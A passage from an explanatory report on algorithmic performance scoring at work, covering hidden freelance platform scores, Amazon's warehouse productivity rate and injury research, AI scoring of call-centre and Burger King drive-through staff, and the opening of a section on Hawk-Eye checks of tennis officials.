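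Rahman calls this form of control an "invisible cage", in which people cannot predict the criteria for success or changes to them. The phrase adapts the "iron cage", the sociologist Max Weber's image of people trapped by rational, impersonal rules. Employees in a traditional bureaucracy can usually read those rules.

### Experimenting and holding back

Rahman found two broad responses. Some freelancers experimented with changes to see what raised their score, such as cutting their hourly rate or doing extra work for free in the hope of a better rating. Others restricted their activity on the platform, reasoning that a job they did not take could not hurt their score. Some persuaded clients to move the work off the platform, where the algorithm could not score it.

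Freelancers' responses depended on how well they were doing, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already fallen. In Gaskell's summary, highly rated freelancers who got much of their income from the platform tended to experiment after their score fell, hoping to regain their old score. Those whose score had not fallen tended to avoid experimenting in order to protect it.

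These differences make sense given what each person stood to lose. A freelancer with a near-perfect score has little to gain from another good rating and a lot to lose from a bad one, so avoiding risky clients is sensible. After an unexplained drop in score, holding back no longer looks safe, and someone who needs the income can't wait the way a freelancer with other sources of work can.

The accounts differ on who moved work off the platform. In the Marxist Sociology post, Rahman says it was dependent freelancers whose scores had fallen, while those who depended less on the platform looked for freelance work elsewhere. Gaskell treats it as a way of holding back. Moving work off the platform could serve both purposes, since it lets a freelancer keep earning from a client while avoiding another rating. It was also risky, because the platform could suspend people for it, and freelancers who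 looked elsewhere found no other platform with comparable access to clients.

Rahman's interviews do not show that the three factors cause these responses, because scores did not fall at random. A freelancer whose score fell may already have been taking harder jobs or working less carefully.

### Learning to work with the score

GigStars displayed no score for new freelancers until they had at least six completed and reviewed jobs, and clients rarely hired anybody without reviews. Bellesia and colleagues found that newcomers cut their prices and took small, easy jobs to get the reviews they needed for the jobs they wanted. Software developers did translation and transcription. One designer accepted a job for a couple of dollars, treating the lost time as an investment.

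The score therefore affected both what work people did and how well they did it. A developer who builds a perfect score by transcribing recordings has shown that they are punctual and pleasant, but has given little evidence that they can write software. A client who later hires that developer for a programming job sees the same percentage as if the developer had earned it by programming.

Newcomers were also easy to exploit. Some clients asked for a lower price in return for a good review. Others asked for more work than agreed, and a designer told Bellesia and colleagues that refusing could lead to bad feedback and that the platform did not care.

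Freelancers could learn some parts of the system by trial and error. One changed her job title to describe a rarer speciality and rose from fifth to third in a search the next day. She could see the effect quickly because she had changed one thing and could check her position by searching. The success score was harder to test because it combined months of work for different clients, and she could not see some of their answers.

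Jarrahi and co-authors interviewed 20 freelancers and 19 of their clients, and tried out Upwork themselves. They describe "gig literacies", the skills freelancers develop to use a platform's resources well and to negotiate or work around its controls. This is compatible with Rahman's findings, because a person can become skilled at writing proposals and handling clients without learning how the score works.

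Cameron and Rahman found that freelancers and ride-hailing drivers had the most opportunity to resist before a task began, when the customer could do little to monitor them. They had fewer options once work started, and fewer still when it ended. This helps explain why a freelancer worried about a bad rating would focus on choosing clients carefully. The researchers based their findings on 189 interviews and three years of taking part in the two platforms as workers and customers.

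Some freelancers came to like the score. Once they had a good one, clients invited them to apply for jobs and they could raise their prices. Bellesia and colleagues found that some treated it as a useful way to show clients they were reliable. But 50 of their 66 interviewees had scores above 90%, and people who had failed on the platform and left would probably have described it less favorably.

### Does secrecy stop gaming?

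Platforms have good reason to worry that publishing their formulas would show people what to fake. Rahman notes that sellers on Amazon and eBay have paid customers for positive reviews and used fake accounts to criticise competitors.

Secrecy can even improve honest work. In the earlier example of a worker with two tasks, a bonus for speed alone cut the value of the work from 100 to 60. Suppose the employer pays for either speed or care, with equal probability, and does not reveal which until the end. The worker's expected bonus is then 3√*s* + 4√*c*, half the true value of the work. To maximise it, the worker chooses the best split of effort between speed and care, 36 to 64, and the value returns to 100.

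This works only because the worker knows that speed and care are the things that might count, much as students taking an exam know the syllabus but not the questions. Rahman's freelancers did not know what might count, so they could not divide their effort sensibly. They put some of it into guesses, and some of them avoided work altogether.

Secrecy also did not stop the most obvious form of gaming. Freelancers knew that clients' opinions affected the score, so they could still try to win clients over with discounts and free work. Rahman told Kellogg Insight that when a platform hands control to customers with no stake in it, "there are always going to be gaps".

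A platform can hide both clients' individual answers and the scoring formula, but the evidence for the two kinds of secrecy differs. Hiding a client's answer from the freelancer and from other clients encouraged honesty, as the private question showed. Clients became less honest, however, once their answers affected freelancers' prospects, even though they remained nearly anonymous. Hiding the formula does not reassure a client who knows that a low answer will hurt the freelancer. Hiding it might help if clients did not realise how much their answers counted, though the platform would then be relying on clients' ignorance as well as freelancers'.

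The hidden score spread freelancers out more than the stars had. That alone does not make it more accurate, since adding random numbers to everybody's rating would also spread them out. The platform would need to show that clients who hired higher-scoring freelancers got better work, which Rahman could not test through interviews. The scores may still have bunched at the top. In Bellesia and colleagues' non-random sample, 31 of the 59 people with a visible score had 100%.

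Secrecy also hurt the platform. It earned nothing on work that freelancers and clients moved elsewhere, and it became less useful to clients each time a good freelancer left or took fewer jobs. But secrecy also gave it freedom to change the rules. On the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 511*, Rahman suggested that platforms prefer secrecy partly because disclosing less reduces the risk of lawsuits and of people gaming the system.

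The terms of service protected that freedom. *Hatim Rahman's "Inside the Invisible Cage"* (2024), a short article by Rahman about his book, quotes a clause that let the platform remove any feedback it judged to be against its business interests, with no obligation to investigate whether feedback was accurate. None of the people Rahman interviewed said they had read these agreements. Reading them would have changed little, because freelancers could only accept the terms or not use the platform.

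*Inside the Invisible Cage* extends the argument to high-skilled work in general, where employers can use algorithms to change what counts as success without notice. A review by Katalinić (2025) reports that the book draws on 118 interviews and proposes "episodic transparency" and a role for different stakeholders in designing the algorithms. On the podcast, Rahman said that finding the right amount of transparency would still take experimentation. A platform could, for example, publish its criteria and announce when they change, but keep the exact weights secret. Freelancers would then know what to work on, but people trying to game the score would not know which criterion counted most.

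## Amazon warehouse workers and the productivity rate

The freelancers Rahman studied could not see how the platform calculated their scores. Amazon warehouse workers have a much simpler score, the number of items they handle per hour, which they and their managers call the "rate". Anyone who knows the target can work out how to meet it. But software calculates the rate from barcode scans, which record only part of the job.

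### From scans to a rate

A worker begins a shift by scanning the barcode on their badge, which logs them in to a workstation or handheld scanner. The software then attributes every scan on that device to them. A stower, who puts goods into storage, scans each item and then the shelf. A picker retrieves the items customers have ordered and a packer boxes them, both scanning as they go. The software uses the times of these scans to calculate how many items the worker handles per hour and the seconds between scans, which Amazon calls "takt time".

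Targets vary by job, site and season. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports that new pickers typically had to handle over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the US Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, draws on interviews with 135 current and former workers. Some of those who sealed small packages by machine had a target of 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds.

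A target of 250 items an hour allows 14.4 seconds per item. If a conveyor belt stops for ten minutes and no manager excuses the delay, the worker has to handle 250 items in 50 minutes, or one every 12 seconds. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that even official breaks counted towards the rate, so people sped up afterwards.

Long gaps between scans count as idle time. In 2020 Amazon treated an unplanned gap of five minutes or more as "time off task". By 2024 it logged "unknown idle time" when a worker was logged on but inactive, or had been logged off without a valid reason for a total of 30 minutes in a shift. Time off task now began only when idle time passed an hour.

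Many workers can see their own rate on a screen, and some warehouses post everyone's rates in a common area. Managers can check each person's idle time throughout the shift. In at least several warehouses, junior managers have to speak to the slowest workers every day and explain themselves to their own bosses if the site misses its goals.

Amazon told the committee that it compares workers each week with others doing the same job at the same site, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says few workers lose their jobs this way. In 2020 the system flagged workers in the slowest 5% only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not determine whether this condition still applied.

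Idle time can bring separate penalties. One worker in a million-square-foot warehouse said that 48 minutes of idle time came from several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

### What the scanners miss

For the ethnography, Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers for two years from September 2020 and interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 warehouses in 12 states. Cheon had no direct access to the warehouses and interviewed no managers. Many people refused to talk, some because they suspected Cheon of working for Amazon.

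People who join a forum to discuss their rate probably think about tracking more than their colleagues do, and 13 of the 16 interviewees were in their twenties. The interviews can therefore show how workers get around the tracking, but not how many do or how managers would explain their own decisions. The fieldwork also predates Amazon's current definition of idle time.

The software tracks "direct" work, such as stowing, picking and packing. People who restock stations, clear empty containers or train new colleagues produce few scans. One trainer had to enter a code by hand to avoid appearing idle. Even in direct work, a heavy, awkward item counts the same as a chocolate bar. Scanners also log people out without warning, and the lost time can look like idleness.

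Managers correct these records by hand. When the software shows a gap, they ask the worker what happened and decide whether to clear it. Workers told Cheon that the outcome depended partly on how well they got on with the manager. One worker, whom the software had wrongly recorded as on break for an hour, credited a good relationship with management for avoiding trouble. Interviewees also said some managers reclassified hours to improve their own figures.

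A recorded rate may therefore include several hidden human judgements. Some workers who spoke to the Senate committee used a notebook or a watch timer to keep their own records in case a manager questioned them days later.

### Tricks and work games

Cheon's interviewees described "tricks" for getting around the tracking. Some pickers with a badly scattered route logged out until the software reassigned it. Others scanned printed copies of barcodes in one place instead of walking to each shelf. A stower with ten identical books could scan them all before shelving them together, which shortened the recorded time per item.

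Workers used other tricks to get rest. One would ask a friend at a nearby station to come over and scan an item so that the software did not register the absence. Others left the last scan before a break unfinished until they came back, which gained them a little time.

Some of these tricks are more clearly gaming than others. A picker who logs out of a bad route raises their own rate by passing the route to a colleague, and Amazon gains nothing. But shelving ten books together may really be quicker than shelving them one at a time.

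Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as "work games", an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and published a study of it in 1979. The machine operators there earned a bonus for beating their quota. They treated this as a game they called "making out", and improvised tools and sped up their machines to win. Burawoy became absorbed in the game too, even though he believed it helped the company exploit him. He did not think the extra money explained why he was absorbed. Winning relieved the boredom and gave the workers some sense of control.

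Burawoy argued that nobody can play a game and question its rules at the same time. Workers who were trying to beat the quota were not disputing it, and they produced more for the company. Cheon and Erickson use this link between consent and resistance to sort the responses of Amazon workers:

- **Active consent-resistance:** the worker accepts the target but deceives the tracking software to meet it, for example by scanning printed barcodes.
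- **Passive consent-resistance:** the worker breaks a rule without managers noticing while keeping up the rate, for example by resting on a case of water at a workstation with no chair.
- **Non-consenting resistance:** the worker refuses to play and avoids tracked work, for example by hiding in the restroom or faking a phone's location to clock in from elsewhere.

Most of the tricks were active. Cheon and Erickson thought Amazon was unlikely to block them, because they mostly served its interest in high rates. Workers exchanged advice online but used the tricks individually, and Cheon found little evidence of collective action like the boycott that helped law schools change the U.S. News formula.

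Tricks may even raise the target. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon said it bases expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week. Suppose ten workers each handle 250 items an hour, and five of them start using a trick that raises their recorded rate to 290. The average rises to 270, which leaves the other five 20 below it. If Amazon's expectation follows the average, those five will have to work faster or use the trick to meet it.

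Burawoy's theory does not fit Amazon perfectly, because the Senate committee found that workers there received no bonus or promotion for a high rate. Cheon and Erickson treat the tricks as voluntary, since workers can choose not to use them. But the picker who scanned printed barcodes did so because she was worried about her rate. A person who fears dismissal may play by the rules without consenting to them in any strong sense.

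Amazon has also installed games of its own, in which workers advance by completing tasks faster. According to an internal system that one junior manager showed to committee staff, the games increased players' productivity by 20% over time, compared with workers who did not play. People who choose to play may already be more motivated, so the games may not explain all of that difference. Amazon says the games are optional and that it does not intend them to make people work faster.

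### Speed and accuracy

In the multitask model, a worker whose employer rewards only speed neglects care. Amazon does measure one kind of care by using software to count errors, such as scanning the wrong item, and it can discipline workers who make too many. However, an internal chart covering 2019 and the first half of 2020 showed far more write-ups for low speed than for any other reason. Several workers told the committee that managers paid more attention to speed than to whether people did the job correctly.

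Some tricks also weaken the checks that scanning provides. If a picker scans a printed barcode, the scan no longer shows that they went to the right shelf. If a stower miscounts a batch of books, the stock record will be wrong. The rate could plausibly harm quality in these ways, but neither Cheon and Erickson nor the committee measured whether faster workers made more errors.

### Injury rates

There is much more data on injuries. American employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid, and the usual measure is the number of these injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. The Senate committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses had a rate of 6.54 in 2023, compared with 4.8 for all American warehouses.

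Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, whose injury rate was 5.4. It says this is fair because its own buildings in the comparison average 1,400 employees. But Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so its own injuries largely determine that rate. The Nation (2024) reports that the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, removed Amazon from the average and got a rate of 3.8 for the others. Amazon objected that competitors report their injuries under different industry codes.

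Amazon's injury rate has fallen since 2019, when it was 9.01. The committee argued that 2019 was an unusually bad year, because on its figures the 2023 rate was 27% lower than in 2019 but only about 10% lower than in 2017. The rate has continued to fall. In March 2026 Amazon reported that its US warehouse rate had fallen by 39% in six years, which would bring it to about 5.5.

Amazon still appears to have a higher serious injury rate than its rivals. The union-backed Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) put Amazon's rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of its peers. The Center's *‘Get back to work’* reports that Amazon employed 39% of American warehouse workers and accounted for 56% of serious injuries.

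An injury rate is also a performance measure, and companies can react to it. Amazon often cites its lost-time rate, which counts only injuries that keep someone off work. That rate fell by 75% between 2019 and 2023. A company can lower it by preventing injuries or by giving injured people lighter duties instead of sending them home. The Senate committee also alleged that Amazon's on-site first-aid staff delayed referrals to outside doctors, which could keep injuries out of the official records. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

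### Does the pace cause the injuries?

A high injury rate does not show that the productivity rate is to blame, because warehouses also differ in layout, equipment and goods. Amazon points out that injuries fell while its deliveries became faster, but it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing workers harder. If that is right, the trend is little evidence of how having to work faster affects a picker's risk of injury.

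Amazon's internal research addresses that question more directly, although the company gave the committee only some of the documents. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon paused discipline for slow work, and injuries fell to 40% below their 2019 level. A team called Project Soteria studied data on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks and concluded that the pause had contributed to the fall. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slow work.

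The team suggested that stress and fear of dismissal explained the higher risk. But a person whose back hurts may slow down, receive a write-up and only later report the injury, which the write-up then did not cause. The pandemic also brought several changes at once, including a period of unlimited unpaid leave. Soteria's analysts tried to separate the effects of 42 such factors statistically, but an Amazon economist later testified that they had failed to control for others.

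The Soteria team asked to keep the pause while it continued its research. Senior leaders refused and asked for recommendations that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity. The committee found no sign that the leaders doubted the team's methods at the time.

In 2022 a second Amazon team, Core AI, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that people who handled 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who handled 100, and suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury because of "frailty". Amazon says this analysis discredits Soteria's.

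Core AI, however, compared different people, which does not show whether the same person is injured more often when working faster. Suppose fit workers handle 300 items an hour and have 4 injuries per 100 people a year, while less fit workers handle 200 and have 8. If Amazon slows everyone down by 10% and injuries fall by a quarter in both groups, the rates become 3 and 6. Both groups are safer at the slower pace, yet the faster workers still have half the injury rate of the slower ones. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and that some people might have slowed down because they were already hurt. It also had no data on the targets people were trying to meet.

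In a 2021 trial at a warehouse in Washington State, injuries to muscles and joints fell by 50% when pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job. Their average picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but ended higher than when the trial began. The trial covered only one warehouse for about three months, and rotation changes which muscles people use as well as how many items they pick. Even so, the results suggest that safety and speed do not always conflict.

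Another internal study, Project Elderwand, looked at how many items a picker could handle before the strain on the lower back became excessive. It set an upper limit of 1,940 per ten-hour shift, when the average was 2,398, and estimated that enforcing the limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion. Elderwand also found that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7–0.9%. On that basis, removing 458 picks would lower the risk by only 3–4%.

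Amazon did not adopt the limit. It says a pilot showed that forced breaks were ineffective, but according to its own planning document, the pilot was too small to measure any effect on these injuries. An Amazon witness also testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit.

The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries concluded that the pace of work was dangerous. Its *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* announces a citation for a violation that the department classed as "willful" because three earlier citations had made the company aware of the hazards. Amazon appealed, and in July 2024 a judge threw out the citations. Amazon said the judge found that the state had too little evidence that the pace was hazardous (Insurance Journal, 2024).

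An appeals board upheld the decision that October. The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that the board ruled Amazon had not put its workers at increased risk of injury, and that the regulator planned to take the case to a higher court.

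## Call-centre and restaurant staff whose conversations AI scores

Conversations are harder to measure than the items that warehouse software counts, because two calls of the same length can leave one customer grateful and another furious. Since the 1990s, call centres have recorded calls and used software to set the pace of work. Many now also use AI to judge how well agents handle every call, and fast-food chains have begun to use similar technology to assess the staff who take orders.

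### How software scores a call

A typical call-scoring product first transcribes the recording, then checks the transcript against a script for required phrases, such as a greeting or a legal warning. It also uses sentiment analysis to estimate whether each speaker is pleased or upset, based on their words and sometimes the pitch and pace of their voice. The software then combines these results with figures such as hold time into one score for the call.

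Suppose a company gives up to 40 points for following the script, 30 for the customer's mood and 30 for speed. An agent follows the whole script and works fairly quickly, but company policy requires her to refuse a refund, and the customer hangs up angry. She might score 40, 5 and 25, a total of 70. A colleague who did equally well with a contented customer would get 95, and the difference would come entirely from the refund policy.

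Scroll.in published an account of an agent, Bahala, whose score depended on his tone and pitch, the mood of the call, his use of positive language, whether he talked over the caller, how long he left the caller on hold and how fast he solved the problem. Bahala had learned to steer customers towards words that scored well, such as "yes", "perfect" and "great". A customer's "perfect" is much weaker evidence of satisfaction when the agent has just asked whether Tuesday would be perfect than when the customer says it unprompted.

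Some products also coach agents during calls and alert managers through a live dashboard, according to Salaam's *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Salaam is secretary-treasurer of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that represents many call-centre workers. Agents told the union that some prompts recommended solutions that broke company policy, so they could face discipline for following the prompts.

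### Why scoring every call does not remove bias

Software can mistranscribe an unfamiliar accent and omit a phrase the agent said. It can also wrongly classify a flat or loud voice as rude. According to Salaam, CWA members complained that the systems did not recognise certain pronunciations, and workers of colour reported bias in software that graded their empathy. The union gave no figures on how much an accent changes a score.

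Scoring every call, which employers argue is fairer than judging an agent on a few, reduces the effect of luck but does not correct a consistent error. Suppose two equally good agents have scores that vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the software takes 4 points off every call by one of them because of an accent. If the company averages three calls each, that agent comes out lower about 63% of the time. With 200 calls each, this rises to more than 99%.

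Human supervisors can be prejudiced against an accent too. But a call centre usually has several supervisors, who may not all share the prejudice, whereas the same model may score every worker.

Customers' anger at the company should roughly average out across agents if calls are assigned at random, but it will not if some agents specialise in difficult problems. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied the call centre of a large European financial company, where calls about unemployment lasted 898 seconds on average and calls about receiving a pension lasted 487.

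The mix of calls can also change. Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University in Canada, told Isaacs (2026, *Angry callers, complex calls*) that chatbots now handle the simple questions and leave human agents with the complicated ones, from customers who are already frustrated. This could lower sentiment scores even if every agent worked as well as before.

### What workers report

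For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices recorded constantly, and this typically included sentiment analysis. The share subject to sentiment analysis may be lower, since the figure counts recording.

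Some agents saw unexplained drops in their scores after the software was introduced. Managers and software suppliers usually told staff that it analysed only the technical content of a call, but many of the union representatives doubted this. They suspected that it also graded tone, and that it put neurodivergent people and people with certain accents at a disadvantage. Many managers seemed to understand little about the software, so they could hardly settle the matter, whereas the company running the freelance platform that Rahman studied knew its own formula.

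The union representatives said that sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For an agent who earns £24,000 a year, of which £3,000 is variable, that would be up to £1,200, or 5% of total pay. The usual effect is probably smaller, since 40% is the top of the range they described.

In some call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call that had scored badly, while in others a review was hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. Corrections may make the scores more accurate, or people may resent a mistake less when they can challenge it. Employers who allow appeals may also treat their staff better generally.

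*Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) provides some support for that last explanation. It reports interviews with 34 telecoms call-centre workers in the UK and Greece, who blamed management culture and business models more than the technology.

Union representatives also complained that employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software. The EU restricts emotion recognition at work and will require human oversight of such systems from December 2027, but the UK has no AI-specific law.

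CWA found similar complaints in the United States in 2023, when it surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members with researchers from Cornell and McMaster universities. Most respondents said automated feedback tools worsened their stress. Similar shares said the tools did not make work fairer, easier or more interesting, and did not improve customer service. Heavier use of AI tools was associated with faster work, more discipline linked to surveillance and lower job satisfaction.

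The union has an interest in these results. Salaam presented them to US senators while asking for stronger bargaining rights. CWA's *Activist Alert! Help Fight AI*, an undated invitation to a survey with the same two universities, tells members that their answers will help the union bargain. That title is likely to attract people who already dislike AI.

However, the 2023 survey also found that AI tools raised job satisfaction when they helped agents find information or supported their training. This finding is more credible because it complicates the union's case.

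Scoring every call also makes it easier to build a case against an agent. O'Brady told Isaacs that an employer who wants to dismiss one, perhaps for complaining or taking a lot of leave, can now search AI transcripts for every error. Suppose an agent takes 200 calls a month and makes a serious mistake on one call in 100. A supervisor who listens to three calls has about a 3% chance of hearing a serious mistake, while a search of a year's transcripts would turn up about 24.

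A colleague with the same error rate would have made just as many mistakes, but an arbitrator who sees only one person's may not realise this. O'Brady said arbitrators often do not see such evidence as targeted. Some unions have negotiated limits on the practice, and one agreement forbids managers from tracking calls by keyword search.

### A trial of AI feedback

Fouarge and colleagues provide the best evidence that analysing every call can help. At the company they studied, each agent had a one-to-one session with a trainer about every two weeks. Trainers used to prepare by choosing three calls to review, but both trainers and agents said these calls were often unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about the choice.

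In 2023 the company gave trainers data on all of their agents' calls. The software identified the topic of each call, measured how long the agent spoke, fell silent or put the customer on hold, and flagged habits such as filler words. According to IAB-Forum, the software could also count clarifying questions and interruptions. Trainers decided which results to share, and agents never had direct access to the data.

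The company gave the new training to two of its five teams in May, two more in July and the last in November, after the study period. This let the researchers compare how call times changed among agents who had the new training and those who did not. If calls became 80 seconds shorter in the first group and 20 seconds shorter in the second over the same months, for example, the estimated effect of the new training would be a 60-second reduction.

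The software had analysed everyone's calls, including those from before the rollout, so the same measures were available for all 147 agents and 187,839 calls. The new training shortened the average call by an estimated 61 seconds, or 9% (95% confidence interval roughly 21 to 101 seconds), and new agents improved most.

| | Agents with 0–4 months' service | Agents with 5 months or more |
|---|---|---|
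| Average call before the change | 777 seconds | 555 seconds |
| Effect on total call time | −131 seconds (17%) | −41 seconds (7%) |
| Effect on speaking time | −66 seconds (15%) | −29 seconds (9%) |
| Effect on hold time | −52 seconds (19%) | −8 seconds (5%, not statistically significant) |

After the training, new agents put customers on hold for less time, probably because they knew the answer more often. Their calls shortened most, by 149 seconds, on the topics each agent had found hardest. Longer-serving agents mainly learned to speak more concisely. For example, they had used filler words in 52% of their calls, and the training reduced that share by about 4 percentage points.

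Shorter calls are not necessarily better, because an agent could shorten them by taking less care, as in the model of a worker with two tasks. Fouarge and colleagues therefore looked at customers' ratings, which rose by 0.44 points from an average of 8.23. The rise was only marginally significant, and customers rated only about 7% of calls.

Ratings rose by 0.46 points for new agents. They fell by 0.30 points for longer-serving agents, who supplied most of the data, though that fall was not statistically significant. These two estimates are also hard to reconcile with the overall rise of 0.44 points. The study provides only weak evidence that service improved, though it gives little sign that service got worse.

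The company also collected no data on how many problems agents resolved, because it assumed that nearly all queries get an answer eventually. A customer who hung up with an incomplete answer and called again would appear in the data as two short calls.

Each team had its own trainer, so a trainer who happened to improve that summer could make the software look effective. Similar results from the May and July groups make this less likely. Agents may also have hurried because they knew trainers could now see data on every call. But in one set of estimates the effect grew from about 60 seconds in the first month to about 120 later, which looks more like gradual learning than a sudden reaction to closer monitoring.

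The company may have been wrong to discourage filler words as poor style, since agents who used them in more of their calls got higher ratings from customers. An agent who always used them was rated about half a point higher than one who never did. This is only a correlation, and perhaps friendly people say "um" and "okay" more often. But paying agents to avoid filler words might encourage them to sound less friendly.

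A pay formula applies AI results to everyone, including results that a trainer could ignore because they make no sense. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* reports that where employers used AI call assessments purely for coaching, workers could put the feedback in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense. Where the assessments fed into performance evaluations, the context was often lost and the results seemed arbitrary.

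This fits CWA's finding that training tools raised job satisfaction. The union's contracts already require employers to use monitoring for coaching instead of discipline. Fouarge and colleagues mention no link between the new data and agents' pay, so their results are weak evidence about the British call centres where sentiment scores affect bonuses.

### Do people cheat when monitoring falls?

An employer might reply that coaching is not enough, because some people will take advantage if nobody checks their work. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, tested this in an experiment at an American company whose staff phoned people to ask for donations to non-profits. The company paid callers bonuses for pledges before the money arrived, so a caller could profit by inventing a pledge. To discourage this, the company phoned back some donors and deducted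 false pledges from the callers' pay.

In June 1994 the company cut these call-backs from 10% to 5% of pledges at 12 of its 16 sites. At the other four it raised them to 25%, but varied how many of the results it reported to callers and supervisors. At a site that received no results, monitoring appeared to the staff to have stopped. Neither callers nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment.

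A pledge counted as suspicious if the phone number was disconnected or the supposed donor denied having promised money. Normally, about 2 of every 100 pledges the company checked were suspicious. After a week in which a site received no results from call-backs, that number rose by about 3.

Callers had little control over whether donors changed their minds about a pledge. Such changes of mind did not surge at the first site where reported monitoring fell to zero, so the extra suspicious pledges there probably came from cheating rather than bad luck.

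The threat of losing a bonus can't fully explain why monitoring worked. If a false pledge earned a $1 bonus, it would still earn 90 cents on average when 10% of pledges were checked by call-back. Callers who stayed honest under those checks must have had other reasons, such as conscience, embarrassment in front of a supervisor or fear of dismissal for repeated offences.

Many callers did not react to the change in monitoring. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports that employees whose job-attitude scores were below the median logged 79% more bad calls than the rest. Nagin and colleagues link the differences between callers to how well the callers thought their employer treated them. Poor treatment may encourage cheating, although people inclined to cheat may also think worse of their employer.

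The experiment supports some monitoring, but not necessarily scoring every call. The biggest change came when reported monitoring fell to zero, which suggests that a small chance of detection achieves much of the benefit. A call-back also checks whether the donor actually made the pledge, so callers could not improve the result by choosing better words, the way Bahala could with a sentiment score.

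How an employer rewards performance also affects cheating. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes another call-centre experiment, in which more than 80 workers made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying them based on their performance relative to colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. Bonuses based on a ranking of AI scores would create a similar temptation.

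### Burger King counts polite words

In February 2026 Burger King was testing AI headsets in 500 American restaurants, as Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*. A voice assistant in the headset, called Patty, explains how to make menu items and warns managers when a drink is running low. It can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and report this to managers. Deseret News (2026) reported that the system starts when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the interaction ends.

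Fisher (2026), in *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru*, calls this scoring a familiar contact-centre practice in a new setting. Counting certain words is simpler than sentiment analysis and easy for employees to understand. But an employee could greet a regular customer by name and remember the order without using any of those words, and one who recites them all in a bored voice would get full credit. If managers start to care about the count, the easiest way for employees to raise it is to say the words more often.

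Burger King is also working on capturing tone of voice, according to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*. Measuring tone might catch a bored employee, but it would introduce the problems with accents and manner of speech that call-centre workers complain about.

Burger King told the Associated Press that Patty was a coaching tool. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," the company said, and described the words as one of many signals of service patterns. The Jerusalem Post reported that the words can contribute to a friendliness assessment for a whole location.

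Assessing a whole location gives individual workers some protection. O'Brady described cases in Germany and Italy where employers can monitor only teams, and said that managers often agree with the restriction. But if one person takes all the drive-through orders on a shift, and the software reports results by shift, a manager can check the staff rota to see who earned the score.

Burger King planned to expand the pilot to 7,000 North American restaurants by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. In late November, Wilkins (2026), in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, still described Patty as monitoring whether drive-through workers said "please" and "thank you". QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) listed Burger King among the chains using or testing AI monitoring. Neither article gave results from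 the pilot or said how many restaurants now had the headsets, so it remains unclear whether Patty has made service friendlier.

Other fast-food software is already more intrusive. Waite (2026), in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, describes one app that judges how warmly workers greet customers and another that times their walks to and from their cars. Wilkins reports that an app at Domino's scores delivery drivers' trips from 1 to 100. Drivers who fall below 85 get a reprimand, and too many low scores can lock them out of the app, which they need to do their jobs. Burger King's headsets already pick up what each employee says, so company policy, rather than a technical limit, probably keeps Patty from producing individual scores.

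## Tennis and baseball officials checked by machine

Nobody keeps an independent record of how warmly a call-centre agent spoke, so it is hard to tell whether a rising score means better service. Tennis calls are easier to check because a ball lands either in or out, and the Hawk-Eye camera system records where it landed. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye was recording before players could use it to challenge calls, so researchers can use the same standard to compare officials' calls with and without the threat of correction.

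### How a challenge works

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct the ball's path. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm for a tennis ball 67 mm across. In March 2006 the men's professional tour began letting players challenge calls. Each player gets two or three challenges per set and loses one only if the official was right. A large screen shows where the ball landed, so the whole stadium sees any mistake the official made.

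The effect of reversing a call depends on the kind of mistake. If officials let a rally continue after a ball has landed out, reversing the mistaken "in" call settles who won the point. If they call a ball out when it was in, they stop the rally, and it can't be resumed from the same position. The chair umpire then has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either awards the point or orders a replay. Players may dispute that ruling too, so officials have more reason to dread having an "out" call reversed.

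### Errors on either side of the line

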